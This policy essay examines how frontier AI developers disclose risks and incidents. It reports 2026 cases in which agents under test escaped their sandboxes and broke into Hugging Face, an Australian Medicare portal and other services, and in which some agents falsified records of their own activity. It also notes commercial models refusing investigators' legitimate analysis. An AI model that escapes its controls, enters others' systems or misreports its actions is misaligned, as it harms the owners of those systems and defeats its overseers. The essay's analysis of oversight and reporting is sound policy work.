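METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since a report that sped up competitors could increase the danger it was meant to describe. METR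 had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning, and METR itself was uncertain how to interpret much of what it saw.

The radiation committee of 1995 also wanted outsiders to examine secret work on the public's behalf, but under its proposal each release would have needed the outside panel's approval. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such power. If METR's staff had decided in October that Anthropic's security was too weak for its next training run, they could have told the managers and published a warning with any confidential details removed, but Anthropic would still have decided whether to wait until January.

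## AI capability tests that reached outsiders, 2026

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet let in assessors on these terms when AI models in training or under test got into strangers' computers between April and September 2026. The owners had no prior notice, and the developers could hardly have given any, because they did not expect the models to leave their sandboxes. The owners could only hope for a prompt incident report. Some heard within days of the developer's discovery, but the Australian government was not told for four weeks.

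### Hugging Face looks for an attacker

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. Staff did not know whose agent it was. They had detected the break-in earlier that week and informed law enforcement, and they advised users to replace their access credentials.

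The agent was one of many that OpenAI was running, with reduced safeguards, to test how well its models could attack software. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An alert on July 19 led OpenAI staff to the agents, and the next day staff connected the agents to Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21, calling the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

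For four days after its announcement, Hugging Face was looking for an attacker, and the company responsible did not know it was responsible. Hugging Face's staff first tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, but these refused to process the intruder's commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The staff then switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

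OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's technical report, published in August. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July a security team dealt with an outage the agents had caused, and the tests then resumed. The leaders of the outage response did not understand what the first team had seen. Boston University had a similar problem in 2004, when its first two tularemia infections went unrecognised for months.

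On July 28 OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and that it would keep notifying the owners of such services directly. The day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had described pausing a different unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

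### Three organizations that Anthropic's models reached

OpenAI's statement led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding signs that models might have reached the internet. By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff searched 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them models had got into the real systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's working data.

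Anthropic sent notice to the three organizations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. By then it had reached only two of the organizations. Neither had noticed anything, and they might never have found out without Anthropic's search.

The instructions given to Anthropic's models described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the test. Anthropic therefore saw its incidents as mainly an operational failure, and stressed that OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier while its own had used a connection left open by mistake. That difference matters for fixing the models, but not for the company whose database a model had read.

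Anthropic's record also shows that writing beforehand to those likely to be affected could have done little. One of the three organizations was a security company that the model had not targeted and had no information about, so nobody at Anthropic could have known to warn it. A general advance notice of the test would have reached the company only if it watched for such notices, and it would have had little reason to think the notice concerned it.

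Meta also disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios. Three large developers found the same kind of failure within weeks, after Hugging Face's staff had detected an intruder. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, so the company might have found its agents without help. But Anthropic probably would not have searched its old records that month if the Hugging Face breach had stayed private.

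### A wiki that came out through reporters

Earlier in 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki, a website that visitors can edit. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed the takeover only after Reuters published a story about it. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks.

Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reported that OpenAI then conceded it needed to disclose more, but said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI was partly right, since the wiki was dormant and the harm was slight, so it was not obvious which authority would want to know. But a company does not need an industry standard to tell a website's owner that the company's software has overrun the site.

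### The Australian health portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into the computer behind an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data. The government later said the agent had not reached any personal information.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach by OpenAI's agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on almost 100 pages of documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That was about eight weeks after the breach. OpenAI emailed the government about four weeks later, on September 10, 84 days after the breach.

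OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The email described a vulnerability that an OpenAI model had identified and used, and offered a briefing. OpenAI used a channel suited to strangers who notice a weakness, even though its own agent had already been inside and a company of its size could have contacted a minister directly.

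The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, until staff made their daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email. Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on September 22.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, after calling Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). An inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive" and compared the agent to someone climbing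 a low fence.

The government had itself waited two weeks to go public. Some of that delay was sensible, because announcing a security flaw in a website before fixing it helps others exploit it. But the documents also show that staff worried OpenAI would go public before the government was ready, which is a concern more about publicity than security.

OpenAI apologised on September 28. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company said its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization during training and evaluation, and that it "should have handled our response better". It promised money for cyber defence and a local response team, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on October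 6. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Two pauses in training

In late July, OpenAI stopped training for two weeks while it improved its security. In August it told the public about the pause and announced new protections for its sandboxes.

On September 20, an agent that was not supposed to have internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI published a technical account five days later and paused training again. An OpenAI manager wrote that the company had stopped running its most capable models altogether until it had strengthened its systems. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents since July.

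The delay between event and publication had fallen from more than three months in the Australian case to five days. OpenAI's framework for tracking and disclosing unintended behaviour, introduced in mid-September, probably accounted for part of the improvement, and embarrassment must have helped too. The September report may still have been incomplete, because Transluce, an independent research group, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend.

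Like the biologists in 1974, OpenAI halted its work without being ordered to. But OpenAI alone set the conditions for restarting and judged when it had met them, whereas the biologists agreed on their conditions at an international meeting.

### What the laws required

Almost none of this disclosure was clearly compulsory. Three laws deal with incidents involving frontier models, and each sends the report to a public authority:

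| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar list of incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; under the code of practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

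The European periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

#### California and New York

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents in California. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and the law, examines them in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* and accompanying recommendations:

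- Someone steals or tampers with a frontier model's file, and this causes death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, which means that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

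None of the 2026 incidents killed or injured anyone or caused anything close to a billion dollars in damage, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records of their own activity, which looks like deception. But OpenAI would have had to decide whether this showed a material increase in the risk of catastrophe, and a company that would rather not report can easily conclude that it did not. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it is not publicly known whether the model mainly responsible had passed that figure.

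The law almost certainly did not cover the Anthropic incidents or the Australian breach. New York's Act was not yet in force, and its thresholds are similar. Booth reported that Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the Act, said the version the legislature originally passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Bores blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

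Legislators set a high threshold for reporting because they were writing laws about catastrophes and did not want to overwhelm a small state office with reports of chatbots that gave bad advice. But a threshold based on harm delays the report until after the harm. Under such a rule, the director of Fernhill, the imaginary laboratory beside the dairy farm, would not have to report a broken air filter until the cows had started dying.

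#### Europe

The European definition of a serious incident has a different fault. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use, and later applied it unchanged to the models inside them. It covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly describe the Hugging Face breach, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

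The European Commission's guidelines treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, is similar. Neither is binding, but the Commission is the only enforcer and says it will follow its own interpretation of the law. It is also unclear whether the duty to report serious incidents covers a model that a company never sells in Europe. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal research, but OpenAI had released a second model that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, on July 9, two days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. LawAI argues that the second model's involvement brought the whole incident within the law.

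OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. It has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. If the five-day limit applied to that breach and OpenAI knew of it by August 12, its report was due by August 17, more than three weeks before the email to Services Australia.

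That report would have gone to Brussels, however, although the vulnerable website was in Canberra. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell a computer's owner that an AI model has entered the machine, even though only the owner can fix the vulnerability, change the passwords and check what is missing. The public in California gets a yearly summary that combines all the incidents. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face and Services Australia voluntarily.

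### Proposed repairs

Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 directs California's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to SB 53, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers a loss of control like the one at OpenAI. The most important change LawAI has drafted would base reporting on events an engineer can observe instead of on harm. A developer would have to report whenever a model gets around its controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, or when somebody gains unauthorized access to an unreleased model's file, whether or not anyone is hurt.

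The proposal would change the result for nearly every incident of 2026:

| Incident | SB 53 today | EU AI Act | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Outside | In doubt; OpenAI did not report it | Covered |
| Australian portal, June | Outside | In doubt; OpenAI has not said | Covered |
| Hugging Face, July | In doubt | Probably covered; OpenAI reported it | Covered |
| Anthropic's three incidents, found in July | Outside | In doubt | Covered |
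| Sandbox escape, September | Outside | Probably outside | Covered |

LawAI also proposes applying the duty to every model a frontier developer makes, including those still in training, so that more efficient models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would still be covered. Developers would report near misses and anything else they thought important to public safety. Reports now need little more than a date and a "short and plain" description, and the state has no specific power to demand more. Under the proposal, the Office of Emergency Services could require documents and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish what it found. Developers would have to keep the evidence for five years.

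One objection is that officials would receive more reports than they could read. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million included a minor attempt to get round a control, every billion runs would produce a thousand reports, and the serious ones might go unread, as OpenAI's email did in Australia. Grouping runs that share a cause would help a good deal. Anthropic's six runs, for example, made three incidents. Near misses are harder to handle because somebody has to decide which ones are important. LawAI leaves this to the developer's opinion, which avoids legal uncertainty but lets a complacent company report nothing. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff did not think the alarm was serious enough to stop a test.

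Security is a better reason for caution. An incident report may describe a flaw that others have not yet repaired, and a state office that collects such reports would be an attractive target for hackers. That is a reason to keep technical details out of early public reports, but not to withhold them from the owner of the affected system or the maker of the faulty software, who need them to make repairs. LawAI also proposes letting California confidentially warn other developers exposed to the same weakness, which current law does not allow.

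A third difficulty is that companies find more incidents when they look harder. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 15 states demanded that it preserve evidence and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. A less careful developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose and no subpoena to answer. LawAI therefore wants developers to have a duty to maintain reasonable methods of detecting incidents. In Europe, it suggests protecting companies from penalties when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. I think that protection should be narrow. Sparing a company a fine when it admits a reporting failure makes sense, but Australians would reasonably object if an email to a public inbox had settled whether OpenAI broke the law.

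### Telling the government first

On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These discoveries created a danger to outsiders without any model having to leave its sandbox. The companies told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, but they said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies moved up their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

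Other people had learned of the problem in stages. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

The case for withholding details is about as strong here as it can be. Services Australia could take one website offline, but nobody can replace the internet's cryptography in a week, and a published method would help thieves long before most organizations had finished switching. The outline still gave the public enough to act on, since a bank's engineers could learn from it that they should hurry, even without the mathematics.

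Staged disclosure also has drawbacks. The US government, whose intelligence agencies would find such a weakness useful, had the information before other countries whose citizens depend on the same cryptography. Outsiders cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the news, and owners could not tell from the statement whether its cryptography was affected. No law set the order of disclosure, and the companies chose whom to tell first, as OpenAI had when it wrote to Services Australia.

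## Should frontier AI carry comparable duties?

A growing number of people want the public to have a say before companies build the most powerful AI models, but they mean different things by "a say."

### Calls for public consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers want a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known scientists.

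This is a demand for collective consent, since the work could not go ahead without the public's agreement. But the statement does not specify which public must agree, who would ask them, or how large a majority would be enough. In the Florida Keys, the vote on mosquitoes was yes or no depending on which of two electorates was counted.

Polls show wide support for caution. In the institute's own 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should wait until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or should never exist. In a Gallup poll that year, 80 percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, and 9 percent preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Both questions made caution easy to choose, because few people will tell a pollster that they oppose proof of safety, and Gallup did not specify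 how much development would slow. Neither pollster asked whether people wanted notice of a training run or a vote on it, so the results are better evidence of support for regulation than for a public veto.

### The San Francisco lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Meta declined to comment and the others did not immediately respond (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). None of the companies had filed an answer by the next day.

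The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to forbid unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental tasks, or superintelligence
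- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for interfering with a community's health or its use of property.

American judges dismissed Walter Wagner's fears about CERN's collider as speculative. These plaintiffs have a better starting point, because AI models have already broken into strangers' computers and the defendants' own executives have warned of disaster. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which would make it awkward for Anthropic to tell a judge that the fear is absurd. The physicists who studied Brookhaven's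 collider had to defend an upper limit of 2 in 100 million for the risk of disaster. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Amodei was giving a personal judgement about the whole technology and the physicists had calculated the risk from one machine.

The complaint also cites a stock market filing from that week, in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Reactor builders had the same problem in 1957, and Congress required public hearings in the same law that limited their liability.

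The nonprofits face two difficulties. The first is that they must show they have suffered a loss themselves. They claim to have diverted money and staff from other work to deal with the threat, a kind of loss that California's highest court accepted in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna. The second is that an order would bind only the companies in the case. A developer in China could carry on, much as CERN could have ignored an order against the US government.

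Even if the plaintiffs won, the refusal would come from a judge persuaded by four organizations, not from the public. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That order would be closer to a licence, because it would let the work continue with that oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

### What data-centre hearings cover

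People who live near AI data centers often get public hearings, but on subjects other than the risks of the AI itself. In April 2025 the health department in Shelby County, Tennessee, held a hearing on gas turbines at the Memphis site where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trains its Grok models. Residents talked about smog and asthma. The department was deciding on an air pollution permit and had no authority to consider what Grok might be able to do. It granted the permit for 15 turbines in July.

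The city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025 after crowded meetings about water and electricity. Local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements that kept the intended user's name from residents for much of the process. After the vote, the developer pursued the project without having the site annexed by the city.

There is no well-known case of a planning or utility board ruling on which models a company may train at a site, partly because these boards can consider only the effects their statutes list. This limit makes some sense, since a model's harms may not be local. The turbines' exhaust stays mostly around Memphis, but if Grok helped someone attack a hospital's network, the hospital could be anywhere. However, the limit means that a resident who objects to AI itself has to argue about water instead, which is unlikely to produce good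 decisions about AI or water.

### What a company could disclose before training

The most detailed proposal for prior notice comes from Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), Belfield sets out what the companies that signed the Seoul commitments could disclose before a training run, and to whom.

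| Information | Main use | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Testers, schools and job centres can prepare | Weigh public benefit against commercial harm |
| Training compute | Shows whether legal thresholds apply | Weigh |
| Description of the training data | Shows, for example, whether it includes biological sequences | Weigh |
| Expected abilities and risks | Governments can prepare for them | Weigh |
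| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Reassures people that someone is looking for surprises | Public, without details that expose weaknesses |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the cluster | Shows who is responsible, and the likely emissions | Weigh; full details for governments only if publishing them adds risk |
| Security measures | Helps governments protect the model from theft | A general assurance for the public, details for governments |
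| Names of the testers, with their time and resources | Shows how serious the testing will be | Public, since there is little reason for secrecy |

Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies already have all this information. The items also check one another. Suppose a company announces a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and expects to use 40 percent of that capacity:

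100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

If the same notice gives the training compute as 5 × 10²⁵, about a sixth of that, an official can ask what the chips will do the rest of the time.

The proposal is weakest where it leaves open what to tell the public. Belfield concludes that the costs and benefits of disclosing the dates, compute, data and expected abilities "must be weighed", so a company doing its own weighing could send all four to a government office and publish nothing. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that its next run would start in January suggests that at least the month can be public. A company could give its compute as a range. The expected abilities matter most to outsiders but are the hardest to forecast. Belfield relied on the tendency of models to improve predictably with more compute and data, which has become a less reliable guide as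 better methods produce strong models from smaller runs.

Publishing the information also has a legal advantage. Competitors can break competition law by exchanging plans privately, but Belfield expects no such problem if they tell the public or a government. Bot Mutiny notes that a separate lawsuit already accuses four AI developers of illegally agreeing to slow down.

### How far the comparison with older hazards holds

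| Activity | Who could be harmed | When | Can anyone undo it? | What could they do with a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | Mostly people within some miles | During operation, years after the first notice | Operators can shut it down, but contamination stays | Object, prepare to leave |
| Making a flu virus spread more easily | Laboratory staff, then possibly anyone | From the first experiment | Not once it is spreading | Clinics can watch for unusual illness |
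| First part of a training run | Few people, unless someone steals the file | Later | The company can delete the file if nobody has copied it | Governments can check security |
| Cyberattack test | Owners of computers nobody can name beforehand | Within hours | The company can stop the model but cannot make stolen data secret again | Very little before, a lot afterwards |
| Publishing a model's file | Anyone | From release onwards | No | Repair software, prepare defences |

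A training run affects people nearby only through its use of power, water and air. The people exposed to the model are scattered, so regulators can't decide whom to notify by drawing a circle around the site, as reactor rules have done since the 1940s. Experiments with modified influenza and particle colliders are closer comparisons, and nobody found a practical way to ask everyone for consent in either case.

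Early training is also safer and easier to reverse than most of the older experiments. Lindow could not have recalled his bacteria from a potato field, but a company can delete a half-trained model. If immediate danger were the only reason for notice, it would make more sense to give notice later, when the model could run programs or its developer was about to test it.

The better reason to tell people before training is that the company has not yet spent most of the money. Justice Douglas complained about Fermi 1 that a nearly finished plant is hard to stop. A finished model is even harder to stop, because the company can start earning from it within weeks. Esvelt wanted gene drive plans published early for a similar reason.

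The comparison with earlier hazardous experiments is least convincing on how people could use a notice. A farmer warned of a hazardous experiment can move cows, but a hospital's IT manager would do little differently after reading that a training run starts in September. The notice is useful mainly to a few specialized readers, such as national cybersecurity agencies, outside testers and the makers of widely used software. Ordinary people would depend on those readers, and on reporters and legislators, to act for them.

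### Objections

Companies say rivals would exploit their disclosures, and for some items they are right. A description of training data can reveal an expensive source that a competitor had not thought of. The month training starts and the names of the testers reveal much less, and companies usually publish the testers' names after training anyway.

A thief could also use a notice to learn when and where to strike. Belfield would therefore give security details, and the location where necessary, only to governments, though he points out that very large clusters and their power plants are already visible to satellites. But a government file describing the defences of every large cluster would itself be worth stealing. It would be safer for inspectors to read the security plan at the company and leave it there.

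The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale partly because it fears losing ground to China. That fear is a serious objection to a halt or a consent requirement, since stopping an American training run would not stop a Chinese one. It is a weak objection to a notice requirement that lets the company start on time. People in other countries could also read the notice, which is fair if they share the risk.

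*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, cautions that slowing AI could postpone economic growth and new cures. Giving notice need not delay a training run if the company does it while preparing for the run, but an approval process would. The American gain-of-function rules that missed their deadline in 2025 show how easily a temporary suspension can last longer than planned.

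Others fear that residents would block work that benefits the whole country. Suffolk County in effect blocked the Shoreham reactor, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. But a county that hosts a cluster has no special claim to decide about the model, because its residents bear no more of the model's risk than anyone else. A local veto would also achieve little. After Monterey's ban, the frost bacteria went to another county a year later, and a company with several clusters could move a training run much faster. Counties have good reason to keep their power over water, noise and exhaust, but a notice about the model need not give them more.

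The hardest objection to answer is that notice is useless without a remedy. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a mandatory government test before each release. Under this proposal, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the testers could not block a model, and the company could release it if the testers missed a deadline. People who learn of a danger they can do nothing about may only become more worried. Nearly forty years of evidence from American factories bears on whether disclosure can change behaviour when people have no power to refuse.

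### What the Toxics Release Inventory changed

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The following year, a smaller leak at the company's plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The law requires factories to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, but not to reduce the amount. The EPA publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory.

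Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, and there is some evidence that publicity helped. The economist James Hamilton found that when the first figures came out in June 1989, the companies named lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

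In the same years, though, Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA recruited companies to a voluntary scheme to halve releases of 17 chemicals by 1995. Factories also estimate most of the figures they report. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared the reports with readings from air monitors, which did not show similar falls for lead and nitric acid.

The reporting threshold can also make a factory's releases seem to have stopped when they have hardly changed. A factory that uses 10,100 pounds of a chemical in one year may have to report it, but if it uses 9,900 pounds the next year, it can report nothing. Lori Bennear estimated that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in releases in Massachusetts. An AI developer that kept its training runs just below 10²⁶ operations would drop out of a public register in the same way.

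Disclosure probably reduced pollution, but by much less than the headline figure, and nobody can separate its effect cleanly from that of the new regulations. Reporters could also rank the factories in a town, because a pound of benzene is the same everywhere. An AI register would lack that advantage, because compute, the nearest equivalent for a training run, is a poor measure of danger.

The 1986 law has two other requirements that may suit AI better. Factories must give local fire departments a list of the hazardous chemicals they store, and must immediately notify emergency planners of a dangerous leak. In both cases, specific information goes to people who already need it for their work.

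### A notice for a large training run

Suppose a developer called Larkfield plans a 90-day training run starting on September 1. A workable notice might look like this:

| Recipient | Contents | When | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI regulator | All eight of Belfield's items, with the full security plan open to inspectors at the company | July 3 | Ask questions, inspect, reserve staff for testing |
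| Public | Starting month, range of compute, dangerous abilities the company expects, names of testers and the weeks they will have, a statement on security | August 2 | Prepare, comment, question legislators, sue under existing law |
| Both | Any important change to the plan | Within four business days | As above |
| Regulator | Description of the sandbox and the planned internal uses | Two weeks before the model first runs programs | Inspect the sandbox, ask for changes |

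The regulator has 60 days. If Larkfield settled its plan twelve weeks before training, as in the earlier European example, it can send the notice with 24 days to spare. If it settled the plan only six weeks before, a rigid rule would delay training by 18 days, so the rule should allow a shorter period when the company can show that the plan is new.

Compute should not be the only trigger for the duty, because some frontier models are now trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A second trigger could be the company's forecast that the model will reach a danger level named in its published safety framework. A company could understate the danger in its forecast to avoid giving notice, but assessors working inside the company would have a reasonable chance of detecting this.

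Nobody listed in the table can refuse the run. It is not obvious who should vote on such a decision, and sixty days would be too short to inform the voters. A government that wants the power to stop a dangerous run needs to create that power separately, with a standard of proof and a right of appeal. Even without that power, if Larkfield's notice named no outside testers or gave them only three days, legislators could ask for the reason in August, before the release.

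### A notice for a cyberattack test

In October, Larkfield wants to spend two weeks testing whether its model, with its safeguards off, can break into computer networks. If the test deliberately uses someone else's real system, the company should need the owner's written consent. This is the one place in AI development where full consent is clearly practical, because the company can identify a single owner. Security firms that break into clients' systems for a fee already get written permission, since hacking without it is a crime.

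It is harder to protect the owner of a system that nobody meant the AI to affect. That owner cannot be warned in advance, so most of the protection has to come from people who can watch for an escape and from fast incident reporting.

| Recipient | Contents | When | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| National cybersecurity agency and Larkfield's internet provider | Dates, network addresses the test will use, a telephone number that somebody always answers | A week before | Watch for an escape, cut the connection |
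| Public | A web page with the same addresses and number | A week before | Look up an intruder's address |
| Owner of any outside system the model reaches | When it happened, which weakness and accounts the model used, what it read | Within 24 hours of discovery, to a named person | Close the hole, change passwords, demand the records, claim costs |
| Regulator | The same, with the reason the sandbox failed | Within 72 hours of discovery | Halt further tests until the company has fixed the fault |
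| Public | An account that leaves out any unrepaired weakness | After the repair, or within 30 days | Judge the company's record |

University researchers who scan the whole internet for security flaws already publish their IP addresses and a way to opt out, so that administrators can identify who is scanning them. In July 2026, Hugging Face had no such page to check and spent four days looking for its attacker. A list of OpenAI's addresses would have helped only in part, because OpenAI's models also worked through accounts on other companies' services, and that traffic would not have matched the list.

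The 24-hour rule would have helped Services Australia more, because it would have required a call by August 13, four weeks before OpenAI's email. But the rule would not have made OpenAI find the breach any sooner, so a duty to report breaches helps much less without a duty to look for them.

### The proposals before Congress

Federal officials may already be blocking the release of AI models in private. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the Washington policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Adam Thierer, of the think tank R Street, called this a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can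 be seen and questioned". People can therefore agree that the rules should be public even if they disagree about how strict those rules should be.

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face breach. The table compares their bill with the policy group's plan and a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn.

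| | FRONTIER Act | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information during development | Summary of risks from internal use, every three months | Confidential report on automated AI research, every three months | Periodic assessment by outside evaluators |
| Urgent reports | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Incidents promptly; important changes in automated research within four business days | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
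| Power to halt | Commerce Department can suspend development, deployment or internal use | Government can order a 72-hour halt, then must ask a court for more | Commerce Department must persuade a court first |
| State laws on frontier safety | Overrides them | Allows stricter ones | Overrides them |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar large developers from developing a frontier model without a current registration. The registration covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts but not its training runs, as if a laboratory could register without naming its pathogens. Adding the dates of each run and the expected abilities of the resulting model would be a modest change. As introduced, the bill would require developers to publish a report on each model by the day of its release, as California's law does.

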